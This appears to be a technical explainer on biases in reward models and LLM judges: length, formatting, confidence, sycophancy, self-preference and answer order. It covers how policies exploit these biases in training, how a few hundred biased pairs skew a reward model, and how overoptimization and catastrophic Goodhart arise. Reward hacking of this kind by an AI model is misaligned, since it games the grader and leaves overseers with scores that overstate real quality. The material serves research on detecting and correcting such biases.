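Several of the newer models instead penalized verbosity, and could prefer a concise wrong solution to a longer correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A pooled correlation can hide this bias. Scores from one of these models, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length on RewardBench 2, even though the model penalized longer versions of correct mathematics solutions.

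A reward model can reasonably penalise padding somewhat, but the penalty becomes a problem when it outweighs correctness. Fein and colleagues tested whether this happens. Their longer solutions all came from one model and one kind of task, so the size of the effect may differ for essays or advice.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five LLM judges on pairs of answers in which one had been either padded with filler or cut short. A judge that favours length regardless of content would pick the longer answer in both cases, while one that responds to content should reject the filler but still prefer the complete answer to the truncated one. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o responded to content, and the other three favoured length.

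Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation for either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o, but their test would not have revealed this difference. The length preferences in *Judging the Judges* also varied by judge, and only Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter answers overall. The researchers had to work out which answer was longer before interpreting each verdict, because a preference for length could have cancelled out if they had recorded only whether the judge chose the first or second answer.

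### Removing length by regression

Matched pairs require someone to write new answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) instead used statistics to estimate how a judge would have voted if the answers had been equally long. AlpacaEval was a popular benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judged a model's answers to 805 instructions against baseline answers that GPT-4 Turbo had also written. Its designers originally didn't control for length because, in the data they analysed, people showed similar biases.

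The preference for length made the benchmark easy to manipulate. Telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 22.9%, while asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%.

To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's votes:

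$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\big(\Delta\ell / \mathrm{std}(\Delta\ell)\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the vote, and $\gamma_x$ measures how difficult the instruction is. The tanh function makes the effect of length level off, so a huge difference counts only slightly more than a large one. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

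Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2, $\phi_m$ is 0.8 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then about 0.61, which raises the model's chance of winning from 45% to 60%.

With the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the three prompts. The win rate of an older GPT-4 version rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places in the ranking. Its answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's. The models that dropped furthest were open models trained with human feedback, which suggests that their training may have exploited the judge's preference for length.

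The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena's users may be biased too, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the corrected ranking measures quality alone.

The regression's main weakness is that it can't separate the effect of length from the effects of things that usually come with it. If longer answers win because they contain more information, setting the length term to zero removes that advantage as well. Developers could exploit this by truncating their model's bad answers, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on $\phi_m$ to make this harder.

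### How the training loss can lengthen wrong answers

Answers can also grow longer during training when the grader has no preference for length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced part of this growth to the GRPO loss. They were responding to a common view that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, was learning to reason because its answers became steadily longer during training.

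As originally published, GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, each update follows the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The inner sum is the log-probability of the whole answer, so the optimizer effectively uses the advantage divided by the answer's length.

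Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 400. Their weights per token are −0.01 and −0.0025, so each token in the longer answer gets a quarter of the penalty. The policy therefore learns to prefer long wrong answers to short ones. The incentive is reversed for correct answers, because a short one gets a larger weight per token. Since most wrong answers come from hard questions, the policy could learn to write more on questions it is likely to get wrong and less on the rest.

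Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics. A program gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so length did not directly affect the reward. They compared GRPO with their variant, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and does not divide by the standard deviation. With both algorithms, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to rise more slowly. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this continued growth, and its wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter. Some of the early growth may have been useful, since longer reasoning can solve harder problems.

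Other experiments link longer outputs to wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers led to longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. In a check on 100 GSM8K problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that wrong answers grew from an average of 281 to 295 tokens after early GRPO training, while correct ones stayed at 212. The 14-token increase is small and could be noise.

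Dividing by the standard deviation may also contribute to longer answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) compared training with and without that division on Countdown, a number puzzle. With the division, answers grew faster and stayed longer, although the reward initially rose at the same pace in both runs. The growth in length remained when training kept only the negative advantages, but largely disappeared when it kept only the positive ones. Since Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, comparing it with GRPO doesn't show how much each one contributes.

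The following checks can help a developer tell whether longer answers come from the grader or the loss:

| Check | If the grader favours length | If the loss causes the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Add filler to a fixed answer and score it again | The score rises | The score stays the same |
| See which answers grow | High-scoring answers grow too | Mainly low-scoring answers grow |
| Divide the loss by a constant | Growth continues | Growth slows |
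| Reward only correct final answers | Growth slows | Growth continues |

Both causes can occur in the same run, so a developer may need to change the loss and the grader separately. The last check works only on tasks with known answers, and on those tasks useful reasoning can also make answers longer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same problem with the loss in PPO as in GRPO. All five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided the loss by answer length, even though PPO's published formula doesn't. One was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used. The optimizer may therefore have added to the growth in answer length that Singhal and colleagues saw in 2023, but it can't explain why their reward models gave higher scores to longer answers.

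## Biases toward format, tone, agreement and the judge's own style

Length is the easiest surface trait to measure, but graders also respond to others, such as bold text, a confident tone and agreement with the user. Good answers can have these traits too. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and an answer should agree with a user who is right. To test whether a grader rewards the trait itself, researchers change only that trait and score the answer again.

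### The counterfactual test

Researchers call this a counterfactual test, and the lengthened mathematics solutions in the previous section were one example. For another, suppose a policy gives a correct explanation of inflation and a wrong one. A researcher puts the key phrase of each in bold without changing a word, and a reward model gives these scores:

| Explanation | Plain text | Key phrase in bold |
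|---|---|---|
| Correct: "a general rise in prices" | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Wrong: "a rise in the price of one product" | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Bold text adds 0.6 to each score. When two explanations have the same formatting, the correct one scores 0.4 higher than the wrong one. But the wrong explanation in bold scores 0.2 higher than the correct one in plain text, because the bonus for bold is larger than the penalty for the error.

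Researchers repeat this over hundreds of answers. They may report the average change in score, how often the version with the trait wins, or how often the trait reverses a correct verdict. A win rate shows the direction of a bias but not its size. The bolded version wins both pairs in the example, and would still win both if bolding added only 0.01 to the score.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, counted reversals. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases and starts from pairs of answers that people have ranked. For tone and format, a language model rewrites both answers in a pair, weakening the trait in the better answer and strengthening it in the worse one. The bias sensitivity rate is then

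$$\mathrm{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before the change}}$$

A judge that gets 80 of 100 original pairs right, and then gets 12 of those 80 wrong, has a rate of 15%.

### When rewriting also changes quality

The test misleads if the rewrite changes more than the trait. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining a reward model's scores, includes a set of one-trait rewrites that illustrates the difficulty. In the prompt, a user's model used to reach 68% accuracy, and the user now expects about 70%, varying by about 2 points between runs. The original answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." Replacing "can" with "should" makes the wording firmer and barely changes the content.

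Another rewrite adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will stay close to the estimate. Nothing in the prompt supports that figure, so a careful grader could lower the score. The grader could also raise it, because the original answer ignored the variation between runs. In either case the grader would be responding to content, although the rewrite was meant to test style.

To catch such cases, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten answers and dropped every pair on which it disagreed with the human label. This filter removes pairs in which the rewrite ruined the better answer, but also pairs in which the trait led Gemini to pick the wrong answer, so the benchmark probably understates any bias that other judges share with Gemini.

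Zhou and colleagues' test for gender and race bias has a confound that the filter can't fix. They put a sentence such as "I am a woman" before the better answer. Reward models often then scored that answer below the worse one, and one model reversed 55% of its correct verdicts in the race test. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to discriminatory associations, but the added sentence is also irrelevant to most questions and odd from an AI assistant. Testing an equally irrelevant neutral sentence would show how much of the penalty comes from the mention of identity.

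A rewriting model also leaves traces of its own style, which may raise or lower the score a grader gives. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) handles this with a second rewrite. One prompt makes an answer vaguer, and another makes it more concrete while keeping it about as long as the vague version. Comparing these two versions is fairer than comparing the vague one with the original, because a model has rewritten both.

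He and colleagues add the trait to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. They count the trait as confirmed only if the first score rises and the second falls. A rewriting model that improved every answer would fail the second check.

Judges can also change their verdicts for no systematic reason, and the bias sensitivity rate includes those reversals. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged 75.8% of the original JudgeBiasBench pairs correctly and had an overall bias sensitivity rate of 22.2%. Losing that share of its correct verdicts would have cut its accuracy to about 59%, but its accuracy after the pairs were changed was 65.5%. Roughly 6.5% of its verdicts must have gone from wrong to right, even though the changes were meant to favour the worse answer. Some of the reversals from right to wrong were probably accidental too.

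### How common the biases are

The table gives the bias sensitivity rate for three of the 18 graders that Zhou and colleagues tested: a large commercial model, a small open one and a strong open reward model. A dash means the test doesn't apply.

| Bias | What the grader favours | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Attractive layout, such as bold text and headings | 22.1% | 22.4% | 20.4% |
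| Confidence | Certainty over hedging | 5.9% | 17.7% | 6.3% |
| Agreement | Agreeing with the user or flattering them | 8.1% | 26.9% | 13.7% |
| Authority | Citations, whether or not they are right | 3.1% | 12.9% | 3.6% |
| Bandwagon | The answer that most people supposedly prefer | 19.5% | 21.7% | – |
| Order | The answer shown first | 9.6% | 45.8% | – |

Across all 12 biases, the average rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge. All 18 graders are older than today's leading models, which may do better. Of the content biases in this table, format affected the two stronger graders most. Both were much better at resisting confident wording and false citations.

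Format, confidence and agreement can affect any grader that reads the answer. Answer order matters only when a judge sees two answers at once, so it doesn't affect reward models or pointwise judges. JudgeBiasBench doesn't test for self-praise or for a judge's preference for its own writing.

### Bold text, lists and emoji

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traced format bias from the preference data through the reward model to the trained policy. In votes by Chatbot Arena users, 7.6% of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. When GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval answers, the shares were 42.8% and 16.8%. People and GPT-4 also both favoured lists, but only GPT-4 favoured emoji.

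These differences could reflect quality, since better models may also format more. A controlled test therefore paired 200 answers containing each pattern with copies that differed only in having the pattern removed. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 80% of pairs and the plain version in 1%, and called the rest ties. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rate was 89.5% for answers with bold, 86.75% for those with emoji and 75.75% for those with lists.

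Open graders of that period also had strong preferences, but not always the same ones. FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, favoured bold text in 95.5% of pairs but emoji in only 15%. Training a policy against it would have discouraged emoji.

In one case, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about the length of a 60-metre building's shadow. Both gave the correct length, about 148.5 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the one with the more rigorous notation. When the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred it instead.

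#### How little biased data it takes

The researchers next measured how many biased pairs it takes to bias a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback, a set of answers that GPT-4 had scored, and removed every sample with bold text or a list. They then added pairs to the remaining data in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each mixture and tested it on the matched pairs.

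| Biased pairs added | Bold win rate | List win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each row after the first combines two experiments, one with bold pairs and one with list pairs. Even 0.70% is at most a few hundred pairs. These pairs probably had such a large effect because the two answers differed only in the pattern and nothing else in the filtered data contradicted it. In an ordinary dataset, some rejected answers also contain lists, so the same number of biased pairs might have less effect.

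#### What policies did with the bias

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to exploit a reward model. A policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. As they increased n from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

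Lists also became more common when the researchers selected answers with the baseline reward model, which had shown almost no preference for lists in the matched pairs. Answers with lists may therefore have scored well for another reason, such as length or better content. The same reason may explain part of the rise with the biased reward model.

Training had a much larger effect on bold text. The researchers started with a policy that rarely used bold and trained it with the same biased reward model in three ways. In offline DPO, the starting policy wrote all the answers, and the reward model picked the best and worst of five for each of 60,000 prompts. Online iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds, and the updated policy wrote new answers for each round. The third method was PPO. The last column gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate.

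| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Online iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Offline and online DPO used the same number of prompts, but the online policy ended up using bold text more than six times as often. After one round on 20,000 prompts, it was already about as biased as the offline policy after all 60,000.

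The policies probably did improve in some respects. Online DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.9% to 80.5%, though the score on a coding test fell slightly. The gain on AlpacaEval is harder to interpret because the benchmark's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, strongly favours bold text, and the benchmark's correction removes only the effect of length.

The online experiments also lack a run with the baseline reward model, so they can't show how much of the increase came from the added pairs. Bold text may become common even if no one deliberately adds biased pairs. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a policy by online DPO from the same starting model, using a reward model trained on more preference data. Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 41.5% of that policy's answers.

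### Confident wording and self-praise

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. A grader that rewards honesty about uncertainty should rank answers, from best to worst, as plain correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong. All five of their reward models instead scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.

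Hedging makes a correct answer less useful, so a grader can reasonably lower the answer's score somewhat, but not so far that a wrong answer ranks above it. Training with a grader that ranks answers this way would reward a policy for sounding sure even when its answer was probably wrong.

Self-praise, such as ending an explanation with "This answer is complete and accurate," appeals to the grader more directly. The counterfactual test would be to remove that sentence and score the answer again. In the experiments described earlier, Wang, Hao and colleagues added the bonus for self-praise themselves, so their results don't show how strongly an ordinary judge favours it.

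A related test by Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, "high" would score highest on correct answers and "low" on wrong ones. The correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness ranged from almost zero to 0.35, so most of these reward models were poor at judging whether confidence was justified.

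### Agreement with the user

Agreement bias, or sycophancy, is a preference for answers that repeat the user's view, whether or not that view is right. To measure it, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question and checked which answer the reward model scored highest. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly without a suggestion, because favoring the user's answer might be sensible when the model can't identify the right one.

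When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The older DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but a 2025–26 model from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%. That model also favoured correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, so it seems to have tended to favour the user's suggestion whether it was right or wrong. DeBERTa chose the correct answer only 60% of the time even when the user suggested it, so its 63% may partly reflect scoring errors caused by the extra text.

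These rates are much higher than the agreement figures in JudgeBiasBench, but the tests differ. Fein and colleagues had the user propose a specific wrong answer to a factual question, while Zhou and colleagues mainly made the worse answer more agreeable or flattering. A grader could be unaffected by flattery and still favor answers that agree with a user's mistaken claim.

### Preference for the judge's own text

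Zhang and colleagues report that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models recognize and favour their own text. The usual test compares how often a judge picks its own answers with how often independent graders pick them, because a strong model's answers may in fact be better.

The preference can extend to a whole family of models. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama-based reward model to ignore bold text and lists, then used it to rank well-known models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model still ranked above GPT-4 Turbo, and they suspected that the reward model favoured its own family.

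Fein and colleagues looked for such preferences in 4,800 answers from 24 models. They measured how probable each answer was under a given language model and subtracted the median for nine others, to estimate how distinctively the answer resembled that model's style. This measure's correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model's scores had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of particular language models. The test doesn't control for answer quality, so a positive correlation could arise partly because that language model writes better answers.

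This bias matters most when a model grades its own answers or those of a closely related model, as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 did in training. GRPO cancels a style bonus that all eight answers in a group share equally, but some answers will be more typical of the model than others. A grader that favours familiar phrasing will score the more typical ones higher and push the policy further toward its existing style. When a judge compares answers from different model families, for example to build a preference dataset, even a constant bonus for familiar style can change which answer wins.

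### Order

A pairwise judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which answer comes first. Swapping the answers tests for this. In JudgeBiasBench, moving the better answer from first to second place reversed 7.9% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts, 25.4% of Kimi K2's and 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's. Kimi K2's figure matters because Moonshot had the model rank its own answers through pairwise comparisons during training.

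The benchmark always starts with the better answer in first position and then swaps the two, so it detects only a preference for the first position. A judge that tended to favour the second answer would get a low rate, because the swap would move the better answer to the position the judge prefers.

The half-win rule described earlier removes the average advantage of either position, but with a judge like Qwen3-8B, it would turn almost half of the verdicts that were right in the first order into ties. If the trainer randomizes the order instead, position bias mostly adds noise. The policy can't learn to exploit the bias because it doesn't control where its answer appears.

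Reward models score each answer separately, so an answer gains no advantage from being shown first. However, Fein and colleagues found that the order of options within a text can still affect them. When they moved the correct option of a multiple-choice question among positions A to D, the five reward models' results varied by 2% to 28%. This could matter for prompts that contain a list of choices.

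### Searching for unknown biases

All the tests so far require someone to suspect a bias first. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates that step for LLM judges, starting from a list of seven known biases. A larger teacher model rewrites the worse answers in a dataset to contain one of these biases. The judge picks a winner and explains its choice, and when it is wrong, it explains its reasoning further. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates. It then adds each proposed bias to the worse answers in a separate test set. The bias joins the list if the judge's error rate rises, and the cycle repeats up to four times.

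Running this on seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters revealed 14 to 48 biases in each, including preferences for novel information and for answers that copied the wording of the source text. On average, the biases raised the error rate from 42.5% to 49.4%.

That increase comes partly from the selection rule, which kept only biases that raised the error rate, even slightly. When a search tests many candidates, some will pass by chance. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, which had the most biases, was also almost guessing before the search began, with 48.6% of the original pairs judged wrongly.

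In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) also had a language model propose and refine possible biases, this time in reward models. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. They also found that refining candidate biases over successive rounds worked better than choosing the best of a single batch.

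He and colleagues instead trained a model to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. The explainer proposes specific traits, the two-way test described earlier checks them, and the results are used to train the explainer. On FsfairX, 48% of the proposals from a 4-billion-parameter explainer passed both checks, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. More than half of even the better explainer's proposals failed, which is a good reason to test plausible explanations before accepting them.

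To look for biases, they applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model. After filtering and grouping the results, they had six candidates:

- padding
- polished or technical language
- repeating the user's details
- mentioning uses beyond the request
- firmer wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The last one complicates the finding that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. "I'm not entirely sure" may lower a score, but an exact range or confidence level may raise it by making the answer look careful. Fifty pairs can suggest such a pattern but are too few to establish how common it is.

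A search can also find a reward model's errors without first naming a bias. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model to steer a policy as it writes. At each token, a policy trained on the preferred answers generates several likely continuations, and the search favours those that lower the reward, which should produce a good answer with an undeservedly low score. To find bad answers with high scores, they use a policy trained on flipped preferences and favour continuations that raise the reward.

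In the paper's tests on helpfulness and safety data, the method was more effective than random changes or prompts based on a list of attributes at finding good answers that the reward model wrongly penalized. It was about as good as those simpler methods at finding bad answers with high scores, which a policy in training would exploit. It produces only examples, so someone still has to work out which trait misled the reward model.

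## Why training enlarges a grader's bias

Half a point looks like a small error on a ten-point scale. It can still change most of what a policy writes, because the training objective turns differences in score into ratios of probability. The policy that best trades off the average score against the KL penalty gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

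where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers are equally probable at the start and one scores 0.5 higher, the optimal policy gives it $\exp(0.5/\beta)$ times the probability of the other.

Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are long, and the grader scores them 0.5 higher than the short ones even though they are no better. The odds of a long answer start at 1 to 9, and the optimal policy multiplies them by $\exp(0.5/\beta)$.

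| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of long answers | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% | 0.42 |
| 0.04 | about 268,000 | over 99.99% | 0.45 |

True quality is the same in every row.

The penalty does little to stop this because it depends on how much the probabilities change, and long answers were already fairly common. A policy that kept the reference model's long answers in their original proportions and dropped all the short ones would have a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty would be 0.23 points, less than the 0.45 points the policy gains. Even a trait found in 1% of the reference answers would rise to 60% at this setting. A trait that the reference model never shows would stay at zero, however well the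 grader scores it.

The same formula applies to real quality. The previous section gave an example in which a reward model added 0.6 to any explanation with a phrase in bold and took off 0.4 for a wrong definition of inflation. Suppose the reference model writes four versions equally often: correct or wrong, each with or without bold. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy then gives the correct explanation in bold 98% of the time, the wrong one in bold 2% of the time, and a plain one almost never. Accuracy rises from 50% to 98%, and nearly every explanation has a phrase in bold. A bias does the most damage when a response can't have both the favored trait and real quality, for instance when the grader favors confidence but an honest answer has to sound unsure.

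Lamparth and colleagues point out that the optimum also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies in training, even though a benchmark that counts correct rankings gives them the same score.

A real run may never reach the optimum these figures describe, because developers usually stop earlier and a neural network can't adjust the probability of each answer independently. But the direction of change is the same from the first update.

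### Overoptimization

In the example, training on a biased score leaves quality flat, but it can also make quality worse. This happens if explanations improve up to 200 words and get worse after that, while the grader keeps giving more points for more words. A policy that starts at 80 words will then get better at first and worse later, while its score rises throughout.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as a "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized GPT-3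 policies against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. For best-of-n, the divergence from the starting policy follows directly from the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted two simple curves:

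$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The constant $a$ determines how much true quality the policy gains as it first moves away from its starting point, and $b$ determines how soon the gains run out.

For best-of-n with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. Picking from more samples than that makes the chosen answer worse, and by $d = 4$ the whole gain is gone.

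Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the best-of-n curve when they had results only up to $n = 1{,}000$. The formula still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000 samples per prompt, which makes it more convincing than one chosen after seeing all the results.

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ worked for all sizes, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. The RL curve peaks at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$, so a small change in $b$ can move the peak a lot. For illustration, with $a = 1$, reducing $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance.

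The policy's size had little effect on how quickly it exploited the grader. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards, so it's weak evidence about whether today's policies exploit their graders faster.

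Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. A run with a KL divergence of 10 nats may therefore be barely optimized or badly overoptimized, depending on the method. In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues thought this result could depend on their settings.

Ordinary noise can't easily explain why the gold score fell. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then an answer whose proxy score is one point above average will, on average, have a gold score above average by

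$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain is real. The policy's true quality falls short of its score, but it never goes down. Since the gold score did go down, the proxies' errors must have had some other structure, such as a stronger preference for certain unusual answers than the gold model had.

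The design cannot detect a bias that the proxy and gold model share. The gold model had learned from human comparisons, so if it favoured long answers, that preference counted as true quality, and a policy that exploited it would have looked like a success. The curves measure only how far a policy can exploit the differences between the two models.

#### What later work adds

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods. In place of a gold score, the study used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to the dataset's human answers. The RL curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for length in the training objective changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimization, and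 may have made it worse. Smaller models and models held to a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. GPT-4 has its own preferences for length and format, so its verdicts are a weaker gold standard than the one in the 2022 study.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the amount of preference data and the divergence jointly limit performance. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the best achievable performance grows roughly as

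$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

When the divergence is small, $K$ is the smaller term, and letting the policy move further helps. Once $K$ passes $\log M$ (up to a constant factor), only more data helps, and it helps slowly. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 100 million comparisons doubles $\log M$ and raises the ceiling by about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with both best-of-n and policies reweighted toward high scores.

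This qualifies the 2022 results. A larger reward model still makes errors on distinctions that its training data didn't settle, and further optimization can't recover that information. The newer formula describes the best a policy can do within a budget, so its curve levels off where the earlier curves turn down. Both studies used models as the gold standard, so neither shows how closely its formula would match human judgement.

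### Rare answers with extreme scores

So far the grader's error has been modest and the trait fairly common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered rare answers with enormous scoring errors. They proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

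The proof relies on a policy that almost always behaves like the reference model but very occasionally gives an answer with a huge score. If it gives such an answer with probability $p$, and the reference model does so with a much smaller probability $q$, the KL divergence is roughly $p \log(p/q)$. The policy can raise its average score by 10 points by giving an answer worth 1,000 points once in 100 tries, or one worth a million points once in 100,000.

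| Score of the rare answer | How often the policy gives it | KL divergence if $q = 1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if $q = e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ = 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.16 nats | 10 nats |
| $t$ = 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the light tail, the answers become rarer so quickly that the extra 10 points always require about 10 nats of divergence. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks toward zero as the scores get more extreme. The policy can then reach any average score with almost no divergence, while nearly all its answers stay as they were and true quality doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

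Kwa and colleagues also proved that gradually relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has a light tail but no upper limit. They acknowledge that the independence condition is the weak point. A length bias usually violates it because longer answers tend to contain more information, so the error and the quality rise together.

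To see which case applies, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on random tokens looked roughly normal for the smaller model, but the shape of the distribution was ambiguous for the larger one, Starling. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and those scores looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would let a policy raise its average reward much while staying close to its starting model. Giving the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the starting model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

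That is reassuring about two small models from before mid-2024, though even a thorough search can miss a rare string. Also, the policies in the argument exist in principle, but training may never find them because a policy learns from its own samples. In the first row of the table, the reference model would give the 1,000-point answer once in a billion tries.

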